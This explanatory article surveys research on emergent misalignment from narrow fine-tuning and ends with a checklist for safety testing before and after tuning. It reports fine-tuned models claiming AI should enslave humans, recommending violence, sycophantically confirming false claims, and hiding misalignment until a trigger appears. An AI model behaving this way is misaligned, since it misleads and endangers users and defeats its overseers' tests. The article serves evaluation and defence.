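Refusal tests consist of harmful requests, so they can miss a model that gives harmful answers to innocent questions, which can happen through emergent misalignment. In the main experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The training set had 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

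The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence as a quick way to make money.

The security flaws alone don't explain the effect, and the purpose implied by the training data also seems to matter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

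Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data. Most still measured it the original way, with a small set of questions and a single overall rate. Domingues and colleagues instead built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 prompts covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning and leaves out prompts on the subject of the training data. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways.

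EMERGE also shows that a score can depend on how refusals are counted. For dangerous content, a refusal counts as a good answer. For flattery or false claims, EMERGE excludes refusals because they contain nothing to check. Suppose a model gives 10 false answers to 100 questions, and after fine-tuning it refuses 80 and gives 5 false answers to the other 20. Its rate of false answers rises from 10% to 25% if refusals are excluded, but falls to 5% if they are included. A benchmark therefore also has to report the refusal rate.

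For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no broad misalignment, which is reassuring for benign fine-tuning. However, the study used only one seed per combination and a low learning rate, so harsher training might do more damage. A company should also check that its data are benign, since a tutoring firm that trained on an archive of wrong answers would be closer to the bad-advice experiments than to the controls.

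Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a few directions representing a kind of character in the original model's internal states. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

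Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 chatbot prompts were to the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship may be weaker for individual prompts.

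Code versions of the data produced far less misalignment than advice versions of the same content, with an average difference of 52.5%. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but not in one trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse.

The persona experiments are strong evidence that shared directions can cause misalignment, since removing and adding them had the predicted effects. The results from Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that no single direction covers every dataset. They also give practitioners a reason to include everyday questions formatted like the training data in their tests, since the harm is more likely to appear there than on distant subjects.

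Existing defences reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it, according to Domingues and colleagues' review of earlier work. Some defences only hide it, so that a model passes the standard questions but still misbehaves when the context contains a particular trigger. Repair seems easier, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have found several ways to realign an affected model quickly.

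### Containing the damage with 300 good examples

*Selective Generalization* tested whether a small set of good examples could confine bad behaviour to one subject. Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice about medicine but behaved well otherwise. Such a model would be undesirable in practice, but the experiment separates the behaviour that training should change from the behaviour it should preserve. To protect good behaviour outside medicine, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct.

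Simply mixing these examples into the training data made general alignment slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. Azarbal and colleagues think the model overfits to the few good examples without learning to behave well in general.

In Azarbal and colleagues' comparison, the two methods with the best trade-offs were a KL penalty and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They applied the KL penalty only to the good examples, so it didn't directly counter what the model learned from the task data. The penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested on algebra with swapped operators did, because it applied to every task token. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA, which trains the task and the good conduct in separate sets of directions, did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their charts.

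Mixing in a larger and more varied set of safety examples protected the medical model better than the 300 did. Kaczér and colleagues found that their model still learned the swapped operators with batches of safe data mixed in, so a model can learn an unusual task despite mixing.

In a second experiment, the training data contained nothing openly bad. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some of them, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so the model always agreed. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm false claims, including ones about capital cities and medicine, even when it could give the right answer.

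The protective examples showed the assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that conflicts with the protective examples, gave the best balance. A KL penalty and a penalty on changes to internal states also looked promising. Results varied widely across six seeds, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers needed corrections about common divisors to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic.

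This seriously limits how well a few good examples can protect alignment, because a company can't write examples for every subject on which its model might go wrong. A refusal test also wouldn't detect the flattery, since a tutor that confirms wrong answers could keep all its refusals and still be badly misaligned for its job.

### Passing now and failing later

A model may pass every test on the day of release and fail after its next update. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, but it lost its perfect score after further training on 100 harmless examples. The first score was accurate, but it didn't predict how the model would respond to more training.

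Some methods are meant to make refusal survive later fine-tuning. RSN-Tune looks for "safety neurons", units that are consistently active on harmful requests. It excludes those that also matter for general tasks and trains the rest on refusals. In principle, later training on harmless data should disturb refusal less.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that their own version of RSN-Tune made models safer after benign fine-tuning, and the original code gave no improvement in their tests either. The method might still work in other settings, but a firm would need to test it on its own model before relying on it.

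### What fine-tuning services check

When companies fine-tune through a commercial service, the provider runs some checks. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in June 2025, the training log listed a safety evaluation. Training on Alpaca or Dolly made the model less harmful, though it had made their open models more harmful. They inferred that OpenAI had added safeguards, but couldn't tell whether these acted during training or when the model answered. They also report that OpenAI screens training data for openly harmful examples, and that it flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of their test questions.

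These checks don't guarantee safe answers, as Zhang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on database queries. Li, He and colleagues, who developed the TRACE patch, report that services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google let customers choose the data, the number of epochs and the learning rate. The provider can't anticipate every combination, so the customer needs its own test.

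### A minimal test before and after tuning

A small company could run the following test without special equipment:

1. **Set the limits first.** Before training, decide how much harmful compliance, extra over-refusal and lost task skill is acceptable. Fix the system prompt, temperature, answer length and judge.
2. **Collect four sets of prompts.** Use the 330 HEx-PHI requests, with some disguised ones added; the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, with harmless but sensitive questions from the company's own subject; about 100 everyday questions that ask for advice or opinions; and task examples kept out of training.
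3. **Match the task's format.** If the model learns to answer with single letters, turn some harmful requests into multiple-choice questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest this because ordinary requests may produce only meaningless letters.
4. **Test the aligned model.** Generate several answers to each prompt at the temperature users will have. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 10% of the time, one attempt will miss it 90% of the time and ten attempts will miss it 35% of the time.
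5. **Fine-tune and repeat.** Use the same prompts and settings on the exact version that will go to users, including any adapter, safety prompt or filter.
6. **Score every answer twice.** Run a phrase search that recognises both kinds of apostrophe, and a judge that sees the whole answer and can label it as refusal, safe help, harmful help or nonsense. Read all the disagreements by hand, and a random sample of the rest.
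7. **Compare prompt by prompt.** Look at every request the aligned model refused and the fine-tuned model answered, and every harmless one where the reverse happened. Check the everyday questions for false agreement and dangerous advice.
8. **Repeat after every change.** Another round of tuning, a merge or a new system prompt calls for the whole test again. To see how fragile the refusals are, train a spare copy on 100 harmless examples and test that too.

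The results need some allowance for chance. If the tutoring firm wants 95% confidence that harmful compliance is below 2%, its model can fail on at most two of the 330 HEx-PHI requests. Three failures are only 0.9%, but a model with a true rate of 2% would have three or fewer failures about one time in ten. The calculation also assumes that users' harmful requests resemble the ones in the test.

A firm choosing between two methods, rather than checking one finished model, should train each with at least three random seeds. Otherwise it may choose a method only because its run was lucky.
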